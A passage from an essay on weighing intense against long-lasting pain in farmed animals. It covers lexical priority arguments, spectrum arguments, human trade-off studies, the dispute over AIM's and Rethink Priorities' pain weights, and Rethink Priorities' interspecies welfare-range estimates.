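Counting lost pleasure in this way simply applies Bentham's rule to pleasure as well as pain. A stronger version is that a long stretch without pleasure is worse than the missing moments added together, because it can make a whole life not worth living. On either version, lost pleasure may need a lot of weight to make the lameness the greater harm again. If pain counts by its fourth power, losing a minute's pleasure would have to matter about 16 times as much as a minute of the lameness itself. The view is also awkward because a hen in a bare cage has few pleasures to lose, so the same injury counts for less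 in her case, unless we compare her life with the one she could have had.

### Haydn and the oyster

Roger Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) illustrates a notorious problem with multiplying intensity by duration. An angel offers a soul in heaven a choice of two lives. One is that of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be cheerful, popular and successful and will die at 77. The other is that of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but who can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's pleasure is on average a thousand times as intense as the oyster's, the oyster's total pleasure overtakes his after 77,000 years. Most people would presumably still choose Haydn. Giving steeper weights to intensity doesn't solve the problem, because the oyster's total would still overtake Haydn's, only later.

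John Stuart Mill responded in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to a related complaint, that a philosophy of pleasure was fit only for swine. He argued that some pleasures are so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters in comparison. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a modern theory with lexical thresholds and applies it to suffering and the length of a life as well.

Haydn also has music, friends and achievements, so people may choose his life because they think pleasure isn't the only thing worth having. Many people hold a similar view about pain, that no length of mild headache could be as bad as two years of torture, but neither life in that comparison contains anything else to explain the preference.

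### The case for lexical priority

Knutsson and Vinding (2024) describe suffering-focused ethics as a family of views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering. Not all of these views are lexical, but the one Magnus Vinding defends in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) is. He gives priority to suffering that the sufferer cannot consent to even when trying their hardest, and that they consider, if only for a moment, too bad for any good to outweigh. Animals can't judge whether a good outweighs their suffering, so he extends the priority to animal suffering that feels about as intense.

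Vinding argues that we should side with those who are worst off. He gives the example of Dax Cowart, an American pilot who was burned over two thirds of his skin in a gas explosion in 1973. Cowart asked to die, but doctors treated him against his will for 14 months. He later became a lawyer, married and considered his life happy, yet he still wished that he had died instead of being treated, and Vinding is unwilling to tell him he was wrong.

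The case supports some of Vinding's claims better than others. Cowart was looking back from a calm and happy life, so we can't dismiss his judgement as the panic of the moment. But his ordeal lasted more than a year and he was comparing it with happiness, so his case is little evidence about whether a few seconds of unbearable pain are worse than months of pain just short of unbearable. Vinding thinks that, in theory, even a split second of unbearable suffering is worse than any length of bearable suffering.

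Vinding imagines two rooms. In one, somebody is roasting inside a hollow metal bull, and in the other, any number of people have mild headaches. He says that if we could end the suffering in only one room, we should end the torture. Jonathan Leighton likewise held in *The Battle for Compassion* (2011) that one person's torture is incomparably worse than a million people's mild hangovers. Few would disagree about these examples, though spreading the mild pain over many people raises a separate question about adding up suffering across individuals.

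Whether lexical priority favours working on slaughter depends on where unbearable pain begins. In Schuck-Paim and colleagues' figures, low-damage stunning causes some excruciating pain and average lameness causes none, but lameness causes far more disabling pain. Slaughter therefore comes first if only excruciating pain is unbearable, but lameness comes first by a factor of more than 800 if disabling pain is unbearable too.

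When we can't tell which suffering is unbearable, Vinding advises reducing the greatest expected amount of it. Let p be the probability that disabling pain is unbearable, and count all unbearable seconds equally. On the same figures, lameness has an expected 193,068p unbearable seconds and stunning has 70 + 156p. Lameness is the bigger concern once p exceeds about 1 in 2,756, which matches the break-even weight for the same two harms when hurtful pain counts for nothing. A person who is unsure of the threshold therefore acts much like someone with a large but finite exchange rate, and may well prioritize suffering during life over suffering at slaughter.

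### A series of slightly milder pains

Stuart Rachels (1998) and Larry Temkin devised a series of pains that challenges lexical priority, although both had a different aim. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes one of Rachels's versions. It starts with one year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly less intense pain, then 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense again, and after 25 steps it reaches 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each step seems worse than the one before, because a hundredfold increase in duration easily makes up for a slight drop in intensity. Yet the mild pain at the end seems better than the agony at the start.

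Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, states the argument with three premises:

1. A finite series of intensities runs from torture down to a hangnail, and neighbouring intensities differ only slightly.
2. For any pain, there is some much longer duration at which a slightly milder pain would be worse.
3. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. (Philosophers call this transitivity.)

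It follows that some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. Bentham's rule implies this even without the argument, and so does giving more intense pain a higher weight, as long as the weights stay finite. Someone who gives avoiding torture lexical priority over avoiding milder pain has to reject one of the argument's premises.

Rachels rejected transitivity. Temkin, more cautiously, says he has shown that several compelling beliefs are incompatible, without deciding which to reject. Pummer argues that giving up transitivity doesn't remove the difficulty. His argument starts from the fact that enough years of torture are worse than two years of it. If more time can always offset a slight drop in intensity, then enough years of slightly milder pain are also worse than those two years of torture. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that enough years of pain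 from a hangnail are worse too. Each step makes a direct comparison with the same two years of torture, so the argument doesn't rely on transitivity.

One way to reject the remaining premise, about slight differences, is to say that extra duration eventually stops mattering much, so that a vastly longer pain is barely worse. Another is to say that a barely perceptible difference in intensity sometimes outweighs any difference in duration. Pummer finds both implausible. Voorhoeve, in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample*, is more suspicious of our judgements about neighbouring pains. He argues that when two options look alike in one respect, people often ignore that respect and choose by the other. We may therefore be overlooking small losses of intensity that matter once 25 of them add up. This weakens the evidence for the premise, but it doesn't identify a step at which the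 premise is false.

### Thresholds and their edges

One reply is to accept a threshold and explain why it isn't arbitrary. Vinding suggests the point at which a sufferer can no longer consent. He compares it to stretching a spring, which pulls harder until one more tiny tug breaks it. Similarly, a slightly hotter object might produce a much worse experience. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* locates the threshold in how the sufferer evaluates the experience, since the strength of the stimulus is a poor guide. But the steps in Rachels's series are slight differences in how bad the pain feels. The spring comparison helps only if no such series exists, because suffering itself jumps somewhere between mild and unbearable. This claim about minds could turn out to be false.

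Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, collects alternatives that don't involve a jump. In one, each extra amount of the same mild pain adds less to the total than the one before. If the first hour of a headache counts as 1, the second as a half, the third as a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2, so any pain that counts as more than 2 outweighs any number of hours of headache. It seems odd that an hour of headache matters less because of the hours before it. Vinding replies that the hours could count equally when we compare headaches with headaches, and less only when we compare them with more intense suffering. This avoids the oddity, but it gives the same hour different weights in different comparisons.

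He finds it more plausible that the edge is vague. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a line, the first 2.5 metres tall and each a millimetre shorter than the last. It seems that a millimetre can't make the difference between tall and not tall, yet the person at the end is only 1.5 metres. Nobody concludes that everyone in the line is tall. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that some arguments of Rachels's kind go wrong in the same way. On one standard theory of vagueness, there is a cut-off between tall and not tall, but no particular person at whom it determinately falls. Likewise, there could be a point in the series where extra time no longer makes up for the pain being slightly milder, but no determinate fact about where that point is. Thomas doesn't claim that this is the best answer to every series.

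Another option is to treat "worse than any amount of" as true to a degree. In a toy model of Vinding's, each pain is lexically worse than its neighbour to degree 0.01, and over 100 steps this adds up to 1. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, works out when that kind of answer is coherent. Transitivity then comes in several versions, and only the stronger ones make the series argument valid. Knutsson tentatively finds almost all of these stronger versions intuitively problematic, but a few might be acceptable.

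Lexical priority is still defensible after the series argument, but a defender has to choose between a real jump in suffering, a limit on how much duration can add, and a threshold with a blurred edge. The blurred edge seems the easiest to accept in theory, but it is hard to apply on a farm because much serious farm pain is disabling pain, such as severe lameness, which may fall inside the blur.

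### Speed limits and neglected pain

Huemer (2008), in *In defence of repugnance*, argues against the lexical idea by pointing to the risks people accept for convenience. If one death is worse than any number of mild headaches, it is presumably also worse than any amount of inconvenience. Governments would then have to lower speed limits drastically, since this would save at least some lives and people would lose only time. Applying the same reasoning to every other convenience that sometimes kills would produce a society in which hardly anyone would want to live. Crashes also burn and crush people, so the argument works just as well with unbearable pain in place of death.

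A defender can reply that most drivers accept the risk for themselves, and that if everyone drove very slowly, some people would suffer extremely for other reasons, such as ambulances arriving late. The first reply doesn't apply to animals, because they haven't accepted any risk. Hungerford reports that slaughter lines run at up to 140 birds a minute and that about 55,000 American chickens a month are still breathing when they enter the scalding tank. Someone who gives lexical priority to preventing extreme suffering should slow the lines until this stops, even if millions of birds then spend longer in crates, provided that the wait doesn't become unbearable for any of them. Some people would be content with that result, but it is harder to accept if the slower line saves only one bird.

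Milder pain would also get almost no attention. A funder unsure which pain is worst could split money among several candidates, but would relieve ordinary lameness for its own sake only if nothing more could be done about agony. Milder pain could break ties between options that relieve agony equally, but such ties are too rare to help. Vinding's practical answer is that large amounts of intense suffering usually include some that is unbearable, so we should stay well below the point where suffering becomes unbearable. This gives a reason to relieve severe lameness, but not the thousands of hours of annoying pain that caged hens experience.

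The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes a weaker view, on which extreme suffering has a finite weight so great that no physically possible amount of milder suffering could outweigh it. The series argument does not apply to this view because the weight is finite. But in practice the view gives the same ranking as the stronger view, so milder pain would still be neglected unless the weight were more moderate.

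Huemer also argues that lexical intuitions arise because people can't grasp enormous durations, so he suggests shrinking the short experience instead of stretching the long one. A second of ecstasy doesn't seem better than a thousand years of mild pleasure, and one could ask whether a second of torture seems worse than a thousand years of mild pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that someone may deny that any amount of ugly art is as bad as extreme suffering because they see a difference in kind, not because they fail to imagine a lot of ugly art. That is fair, but ugly art and agony are plainly different kinds of thing, while the two sides dispute whether mild pain and agony are. Huemer's one-second test seems more informative because it removes the large numbers from one side, and intuitions do seem to weaken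 when the agony is that short.

### Does pain come in multiples?

All this arithmetic assumes that one pain can be, say, 20 times as intense as another. Such comparisons require a ratio scale, like the one used for length. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, like the order in which runners finish a race.

In *An Essay on Philosophical Method* (1933), R. G. Collingwood doubted that pains can be measured as well as ranked. As he moved his hand towards a fire, he felt a faint warmth, then a pleasant heat, then a dull pain and then a sharp one. Each increase also changed the kind of feeling, so he saw no single quantity that the sharp pain had more of. Heather Browning raises a problem with existing measures in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons* (2022). She notes that most scoring systems for farm animal welfare are ordinal, and that those that look more precise don't clearly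 meet the standards for a ratio scale. Better research might produce such a scale if the problem lies only in current measures, but not if Collingwood is right that pain has no underlying quantity to measure.

An ordinal scale, which only ranks pains, would most undermine the simple method of multiplying intensity by duration. On such a scale, the agony of our invented chicken could be numbered 100,000 instead of 100, since either number ranks it above the lameness at 5. The agony would then count as about twice as bad as the lameness instead of 1/480 as bad, with no change in what she felt. Mayerfeld's "four times more intense" would also lose its meaning, but his view could still be stated as a list of direct judgements, such as that an hour of one pain is as bad as a week of another.

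Counting blocked pleasure would still be partly possible. Observers can check whether a lame bird still plays or explores, but they couldn't say how many units of pleasure she has lost. Lexical priority would be unaffected because it needs only an order and a threshold, but that doesn't make it true. If every difference in kind carried lexical priority, Collingwood's slightly hotter fire would outrank any duration of the slightly cooler one, which hardly anyone believes. Vinding makes the more modest point that a pain rated 100 isn't made up of a hundred mild pains, and that we shouldn't assume badness behaves like money.

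One can reply to Collingwood by building the scale from trade-offs, as Skyrms and Narens do, even if a dull pain and a sharp one feel quite different. But this works only if some duration of the milder pain is as bad as the worse pain, and believers in lexical priority deny that any duration of mild pain is as bad as unbearable pain. Pointing to such a scale therefore can't refute them. One would first have to find out whether people and animals make these trade-offs consistently, and at what rates.

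## How much worse is severe pain? The evidence

Researchers have rarely asked people in pain how much more of a mild pain they would accept to escape a severe one. Schuck-Paim and colleagues searched the medical literature for first-hand comparisons and describe only four studies, all with human patients. They also include laboratory work on shocks and burns, which gives much larger ratios. The ratios range from less than two to many thousands, partly because the studies measure different things.

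### Trading years of life for relief

Health economists often use a method called the time trade-off. A patient imagines living another ten years with her pain and says how many of them she would give up to spend the rest without it. If she would give up one of the ten years, the pain counts as a loss of 0.1 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as being dead.

Lai and colleagues (2005) asked patients with low back pain questions of this kind about several degrees of severity. Schuck-Paim and colleagues interpreted the results to mean that severe pain was 12 times as bad as mild pain. At that rate, someone who would give up a month of life to be rid of mild back pain would give up a year to be rid of severe back pain.

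The answer can depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Pain quality of life as measured by utilities*, Wetherington, Delong and colleagues (2014) recruited adults with chronic pain at two Emory University clinics. The patients made the trade-off once on a paper form and once in a face-to-face interview. The average losses were as follows.

| Method | Mild pain | Moderate pain | Severe pain | Severe ÷ mild |
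|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paper form | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 6.5 |
| Interview | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.7 |

The interview quadrupled the loss from mild pain but hardly changed the loss from severe pain. It isn't obvious which figures to believe, because an interviewer can correct misunderstandings but can also make people feel they ought to take mild pain seriously.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that these patients were probably giving up years to escape more than pain. A bad back can also make someone lose a job or a social life, which hens don't have. The pain was also milder than much of what farm animals go through. A loss of 0.27 means a year with severe chronic pain was still worth almost three quarters of a healthy year. Disabling pain, which leaves an animal with no interest in play or exploration, would presumably reduce a year's value by much more.

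There may be no fixed rate. Stalmeier and colleagues (2007) studied people who would rather endure a severe illness than die if it was short, but would rather die if it lasted beyond some maximum. For them, ten years of the illness are worse than ten times one year of it. One explanation, compatible with Bentham's rule, is that the prospect of endless pain makes each moment harder to bear. But a chicken who doesn't know how long her lameness will last may not have that extra burden.

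### Women in labour

Childbirth gives researchers a rare chance to question people just before and just after severe acute pain. For *Prospective longitudinal cohort questionnaire assessment of labouring women's preference* (2014), Carvalho, Hilton and colleagues enrolled 40 healthy women who were about to have labour induced. The women answered seven questions before active labour and again within a day of giving birth, each time choosing between a stronger, shorter pain and a milder, longer one. Fox News' *Women prefer longer labor over more intense pain study says* gives the example of choosing between pain at two out of ten for nine hours and pain at six out of ten for three hours.

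On average, the women preferred milder, longer pain to shorter, more severe pain, both before and after labour. For instance, they preferred 18 hours at one out of ten to two hours at nine, and two hours at five to one hour at ten. Intensity times duration was the same for both options in every question (18 in the first example), so a woman who followed Bentham's rule and took the numbers at face value would have had no preference.

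These choices give a lower limit on the exchange rate, whatever the women meant by "nine" and "one". If 18 hours of the milder pain are better than two hours of the worse one, then an hour of the worse pain is more than nine times as bad, provided every hour counts equally. The true ratio could be 10 or 10,000. To find it, the researchers would have had to keep lengthening the milder pain until the women changed their minds.

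The preference for milder pain was stronger after delivery (P = 0.03). Perhaps the women had learned how bad severe pain is, or perhaps their memories exaggerated the worst moments. Before labour, the preference also tended to be stronger when the questions involved more total pain, which would again count against a constant rate, but this pattern was no longer clear after delivery. Ruth Landau, a doctor quoted by Fox News, noted that women having an induction may have a longer labour anyway, so their answers might differ from other women's.

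### Ratings, shocks and heat

Other researchers have looked for a formula that connects a pain's place on a scale with the distress it causes. Wallenstein and colleagues (1980) worked with patients in pain after surgery or from cancer. The scale had seven descriptions, numbered from 2 to 8: just noticeable, weak, mild, moderate, strong, severe and excruciating. If x is the number of the description and y is the distress, the curves that fitted best were

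after surgery: y = 0.99 × x^2.99

with cancer: y = 1.1 × x^2.14

If the exponent were 1, distress would rise in proportion to the number. With an exponent near 3, distress rises roughly with the cube of the number, which is similar to Mayerfeld's view that the badness of suffering grows faster than its intensity.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues calculate from these curves that the worst pain after surgery was 496 times as bad as the mildest, and the worst cancer pain was 94 times as bad as the mildest. They suggest the ratio between disabling and annoying pain might lie in this range. But these figures compare category 8 with category 1, and the seven descriptions begin at category 2. Between "just noticeable" and "excruciating", the same curves give ratios of only about 63 for surgery and 19 for cancer. Between "mild" and "excruciating", the ratios are about 8 and 4.

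The exponents mean very little, because the scale is only ordinal and the numbers attached to the words are arbitrary. If the researchers had numbered the same seven words from 1 to 7, a curve running from 1 to 63 would need an exponent of about 2.1 instead of 3, even though the patients' distress would be the same. The ratio of 63 would not change, but it is informative only if a distress score twice as high means twice as much distress.

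Laboratory experiments have produced much larger ratios. Schuck-Paim and colleagues cite work by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1959) in which the strongest electric shock felt over 3,000 times worse than the mildest. In experiments with hot surfaces between 43°C and 51°C, people judged the worst pain to be 4,000 to 25,000 times as intense as the mildest.

These experiments show how quickly pain increases as a stimulus gets stronger, but not how an hour of one pain compares with an hour of another, since nobody had to choose between a short burn and a long one. Someone could find that pain rises steeply across an eight-degree range and still think that twice as much felt pain is exactly twice as bad.

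The size of the ratios also depends heavily on how volunteers score the mildest pain. At 43°C, heat is only beginning to hurt. If a volunteer scores that as 0.01 and the worst pain as 100, the ratio is 10,000, but if she scores it as 0.1, the ratio falls to 1,000. Volunteers had also agreed to these pains, so even the worst was probably milder than being scalded alive. A ratio in the thousands between a faint pain and a strong one doesn't imply a similar ratio between disabling and excruciating pain.

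### Remembering pain

Researchers can ask people about worse pain than a laboratory may inflict. The Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, asked people to compare the most intense pain of their lives with the second most intense. According to Schuck-Paim and colleagues, most said the worst was at least three times as intense. The average ratio was over 100,000, but a few enormous answers can produce an average that high even when the typical answer is small.

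Memory is a poor record of how long pain lasted. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds, while the water became slightly warmer but still hurt. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, which involved more pain in total but ended less painfully.

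People judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last moments, and give little weight to its duration. Psychologists call this the peak-end effect. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) found it in a randomised trial with colonoscopy patients, some of whom had a milder period added to the end of the procedure.

When people set exchange rates by comparing remembered pains, they probably give too much weight to intensity. Someone who recalls a week of toothache and a minute of agony may compare the worst moments of each and almost forget that the toothache lasted a week. The bias could also go the other way, if people can't fully recall how terrible an agony was once it is over. Time trade-offs and the labour questions state how long each pain lasts, which should make the durations harder to neglect, though people may still picture only a typical moment of each pain.

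The longer cold-water trial does not seem to have been better for people, even if they really prefer it, because during the extra 30 seconds they would presumably have been glad to take their hands out. Judging an experience by later preference seems even less plausible for a broiler, who will never look back on her slaughter and who felt every day of her lameness as it happened.

### Testing animals directly

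In April 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities brought seven animal-welfare scientists, four pain scientists and three philosophers to the University of British Columbia. It wanted to know whether experiments could show which harms farm animals more, severe pain or long-lasting pain. William McAuliffe and Adam Shriver, who led the workshop, reported that nobody there was confident in any single test.

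One candidate method was to repeatedly give an animal a brief, severe pain in one chamber and a longer, milder pain in another, then let it move freely between the two. If it spent half its time in each, the two pains would be about equally bad for it. McAuliffe and Shriver expected this method to exaggerate the importance of severity. Severe pain usually signals that an animal is about to die, so animals may have evolved with little ability to do anything but avoid it, even when the longer pain is worse overall.

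Another option was to make animals work for relief, for example by pressing a lever. If a rat pressed ten times as often to prevent one pain as to prevent another of equal length, the first would count as ten times as severe, and researchers could then multiply severity by how long each pain lasts on a farm. This method probably errs in the opposite direction. Farm pains can differ in length by a factor of 100,000, but a rat can't press a lever 100,000 times as often, so the test would miss a difference in severity that large. An injured animal may also be unable to press at all, so it would be better to let animals work to avoid a pain that hasn't started yet.

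If two methods with opposite biases gave the same answer, that answer would be fairly convincing. McAuliffe and Shriver doubted that the methods would agree, because they thought both biases were large.

Realistic experiments would also be cruel. One of the more practical proposals was to compare an injection that hurts for 60 to 90 minutes with one that leaves an animal oversensitive to pain for about three weeks. The second effect lasts about 340 to 500 times as long, but a broiler's lameness outlasts her slaughter by a far larger factor. Ethics boards probably wouldn't let researchers give hens a severe abdominal infection, and hens that sick couldn't complete the task.

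A brain measurement might avoid these difficulties. Scientists can already tell from a scan, with about 95% accuracy, whether a human patient is in pain. But no known signal tracks how bad a pain is across all conditions, let alone how much pain an animal has felt over its life. Most of the participants doubted that anyone would find one.

The participants disagreed about what to do in the meantime. One argued that brief, severe harms already get too much attention because they are shocking. Another thought they deserved priority because they are easier to expose and fix. For example, anyone can see that surgical castration hurts, but the slow effects of castrating a calf with a tight band are easy to miss.

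McAuliffe and Shriver sided with those who gave priority to long-lasting pain, which is why Rethink Priorities presumes that it should take priority. They argued that moderate pain already gives an animal a strong reason to protect itself, so it is unclear why evolution would have needed a pain thousands of times worse. Such a pain might even prevent the careful movements needed to escape. Schuck-Paim and colleagues argue that evolution should instead have made severe pain overwhelming, because minor injuries usually heal but severe ones quickly become fatal. An animal in severe pain should therefore stop everything else it is doing to end the pain.

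Neither argument establishes a ratio. The 20% credence that the most severe harms matter at least as much is McAuliffe and Shriver's own judgement, not a result of the workshop or a vote by attendees. They also suggested spending about a fifth of resources on the most severe pains, even brief ones.

### The dispute over 50 to 1

Ambitious Impact (AIM), the charity incubator, still needed numbers because it compares projects in suffering-adjusted days. AIM (2024) defined one such day as a day of disabling pain in one human, so it had to decide how many hours of each other level of pain equal an hour of disabling pain.

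In 2025 AIM combined two sets of pain weights. According to Vasco Grilo, one set made excruciating pain 7.06 times as bad as hurtful pain, and the other made it about 62,800 times as bad. AIM gave the first set 45% of the weight and the second 55%, and arrived at a ratio of around 1,000. A weighted geometric mean, which averages the ratios' orders of magnitude, gives about the same result (7.06^0.45 × 62,800^0.55 ≈ 1,050). Because the two estimates are so far apart, an ordinary weighted average would have given about 34,500, more than 30 times as much.

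AIM revised the weights in 2026, after a review of 15 studies and other pieces of evidence. Grilo, in the discussion of Fairless and colleagues' announcement, gives the new values as 11.7 for excruciating pain, 1 for disabling pain and 0.244 for hurtful pain. These values make excruciating pain about 48 times as bad as hurtful pain. Rethink Priorities had earlier matched the four levels of pain to the disability weights that health researchers assign to human diseases, and its ranges imply that excruciating pain is between 240 and 1,500 times as bad as hurtful pain.

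| Source of the weights | Excruciating ÷ hurtful | Excruciating pain as bad as 10 hours of hurtful pain |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIM 2025, lower set | 7.06 | 85 minutes |
| AIM 2026 | 48 | 12.5 minutes |
| Rethink Priorities, disability weights | 240 to 1,500 | 24 seconds to 2.5 minutes |
| AIM 2025, combined | about 1,000 | 36 seconds |
| AIM 2025, higher set | 62,800 | about half a second |

Grilo thought the 2026 ratio of 50 to 1 was far too low. It implies that ten hours of hurtful pain are as bad as 12 minutes of excruciating pain. The Welfare Footprint Institute's scientific director, Cynthia Schuck-Paim, had given severe burns over large areas of the body, dismemberment and extreme torture as examples of excruciating pain. Grilo believed practically everyone would choose the ten hours of hurtful pain.

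A researcher who had worked on the revision disagreed, citing the labour study, in which about a third of the women questioned after giving birth would have chosen two hours of pain at nine out of ten over 18 hours at one out of ten. The researcher argued that people vary a great deal and that many would prefer short, terrible pain to mild pain that lasts much longer. Some of the 15 pieces of evidence gave surprisingly low ratios and others surprisingly high ones. Throwing out only the low ones because they felt wrong would let intuition decide the result.

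That is a reasonable worry about method, but the labour study doesn't seem to support a low weight for excruciating pain. The women rated pain on a scale whose top was the worst they could imagine, and Grilo suspected that what they rated ten was only disabling pain by the institute's definition. It would be strange if a third of these women would choose two hours of pain close to excruciating, when people don't normally tolerate excruciating pain for even a few seconds. The researcher had placed hurtful pain at 4.8 and excruciating pain at 10 on a ten-point scale, and acknowledged that this might be a mistake. If it is, most of the patient studies are evidence only about the three levels below excruciating pain.

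Grilo's own claim about what practically everyone would choose was also untested, so he offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that more than two thirds of people would prefer ten hours of hurtful pain to 12 minutes of excruciating pain. The researcher was willing to bet only $100, and expected the wording to determine the winner, since "torture" frightens people more than "9.5 out of 10". He also thought that a survey should test the ratio with realistic lengths of time, because most animals that experience excruciating pain at slaughter do so for 10 to 15 seconds. At 50 to 1, 12 seconds of excruciating pain would equal ten minutes of hurtful pain, which may be a less one-sided choice.

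### Newer surveys and the price of pain

No such survey seems to have appeared since. Grilo suggested surveying people with cluster headaches, one of the most painful conditions known, because they may have recently felt both disabling and excruciating pain. Morgan Fairless doubted that answers from such an unusual group would apply to anyone else, or that any survey of humans would show how to weigh pain in other animals. The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering has surveyed people about many kinds of severe suffering, but it didn't use the institute's four levels.

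Researchers can also measure pain by asking people how much money they would want to go through it again. Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* describes experiments in which more than 300 volunteers aged 18 to 60 felt mildly painful stimuli, then either named a price or rated the pain on a number scale. In one experiment, some volunteers received a pain-relief cream and others a placebo. The researchers' paper, *Improving numerical measures of human feelings*, reports that in all three of its studies, prices distinguished the more painful condition from the less painful one much better than ratings did. Prices also detected the cream's effect more consistently.

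One of the researchers, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, explains that one person's pain rating of three may be another person's five, while everyone understands what a sum of money is. People still put different prices on the same pain, and a rich person may ask for more than a poor one. These differences have little effect on the results of a drug trial, because random assignment spreads them across both groups.

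It is a bigger problem when the aim is an exchange rate. If someone asks for £2 to repeat one pain and £20 to repeat another, the second is ten times as bad only if the twentieth pound is worth as much to her as the first. Varying the duration could avoid this. If she wants £20 for one minute of the stronger pain and also £20 for 15 minutes of the milder one, the rate is 15 to 1, whatever a pound is worth to her. However, the Lancaster stimuli were all mild, and the same ethical limits would apply to a new experiment, so a price for excruciating pain would have to come from people who had already suffered it.

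### Which break-even ratios can this evidence rule out?

In most of the studies, severe pain came out at least several times as bad as mild pain, although the ratio was below two in the face-to-face interviews. This counts against judging farms by total hours in pain regardless of severity, but it is far from enough to settle the harder comparisons.

Some of those comparisons depend on how much worse disabling pain is than hurtful pain. If a caged hen's frustration is only hurtful, the battery cage is better than the aviary only if disabling pain is more than about 54 times as bad as hurtful pain. The patients' trade-offs between severe and mild pain were 1.7, 6.5 and 12 to 1, all well below 54, which favours the aviary. They don't rule out 54, because the patients' severe pain was probably not disabling. For slower-growing broilers, the break-even ratio on the most pessimistic estimates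 was about nine, which is in the middle of the patients' ratios, so the studies don't settle that comparison.

Nobody has measured how much worse excruciating pain is than disabling pain. Even if hurtful pain counted for nothing, excruciating pain would have to be more than 100,000 times as bad as disabling pain for low-damage stunning to be a greater harm than the chronic hunger of breeding birds. Neither AIM nor Rethink Priorities has used a weight that high, so it seems fairly safe to treat the hunger as worse for each bird affected.

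Stunning and lameness are harder to rank. With AIM's 2026 weight for hurtful pain, low-damage stunning is as bad as average lameness when excruciating pain is about 5,560 times as bad as disabling pain. AIM's figure is 11.7, so lameness is worse unless that figure is too low by a factor of more than 475. An error that large would be unlikely in most measurements, but the two sets of weights that AIM combined in 2025 differed by a factor of 8,900. On the higher set, excruciating pain is 62,800 times as bad as hurtful pain, and stunning would be worse than lameness if disabling pain was less than about 19 times as bad as hurtful pain. On the lower set, lameness would be far worse. The existing evidence therefore favours the view that lameness matters more, but that view still depends on a judgement about a kind of pain that no experiment has tested.

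## Comparing the welfare of different species

The Welfare Footprint Institute defines its four pain levels mainly by how disruptive the pain is, so two animals can both be in disabling pain while one feels far more than the other. An hour of disabling pain is as bad for a shrimp as for a human only if shrimps are sentient (able to feel anything at all) and the pain that disables a shrimp is as intense as the pain that disables a person. We can't establish either condition by watching the shrimp.

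Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, shows that comparing welfare is hard even within one species. In her hypothetical example, Paddy and Sneezy, two otters she once worked with, each get some crayfish, and an observer combines each otter's calls and heart rate into a score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. Paddy may enjoy the crayfish more, or they may enjoy them equally and Paddy may be more excitable. The data fit both explanations, so we need an assumption to choose between them.

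If we assume that the otters have the same capacity for pleasure, we compare each score with that otter's own extremes. Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180, so their scores for the crayfish are both about 55% of the way up their ranges, and they enjoy it about equally. If we assume instead that the same score reflects the same feeling in both otters, Paddy enjoys the crayfish twice as much.

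Similar brains and a shared evolutionary history can support either assumption for two otters, but they give less support when the animals are more distantly related. Even fairly close relatives can react differently to the same thing. Browning notes that mice urinate in a new place to mark it with their scent, while rats do it out of fear.

### How Rethink Priorities estimates welfare ranges

The most thorough attempt to compare species is Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which the philosopher Bob Fischer led from 2021 to 2023. It estimates each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have, as a fraction of the human range. The project's *Moral Weight Explainer* counts only levels of welfare that are realistic given the animal's biology.

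For this project, Rethink Priorities assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. An animal's welfare range then depends only on how intense those experiences can be. Nobody can measure that directly, so the team considered theories of what pleasure and pain might be for. These experiences may carry information about threats and opportunities, let animals compare different options on a single scale, or help them learn. On each theory, some traits could be signs of a wider welfare range. The team searched the literature on 11 farmed species for evidence of more than 90 such traits, including parental care and the ability to drop a habit that no longer brings a reward.

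Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how species were scored. Reviewers judged whether each species has each trait, and each verdict stood for a range of probabilities, from 0–25% for "likely no" to 75–100% for "likely yes". If they found no evidence either way, the trait counted as absent. Each of 10,000 simulations then drew a probability from the range and randomly assigned the trait to the animal with that probability. Humans are assumed to have every trait, so an animal with half of them scores 0.5 on a simple count.

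There are several ways to turn that count into a welfare range. One model from 2023 cubed it, which turns 0.5 into 0.125. The 2023 estimates gave equal weight to nine models, but *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer 2024), the book that reports the final results, uses only three. A simple count of traits gets 60% of the weight, a model based on the number and density of neurons 30%, and a model that assumes all species have equal ranges 10%.

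The last step is to multiply by the probability that the animal is sentient. Suppose an invented animal has half the traits, scores 0.01 on the neuron model and has an 80% chance of being sentient. Its average range if sentient is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.403

and its adjusted range is 0.8 × 0.403, or about 0.32.

The table gives adjusted estimates, with the human range set at 1. The book's means come from Vasco Grilo's list in the discussion of his post *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025).

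| Animal | 2023 median | 2023 range (5th to 95th percentile) | 2023 mean | Book mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
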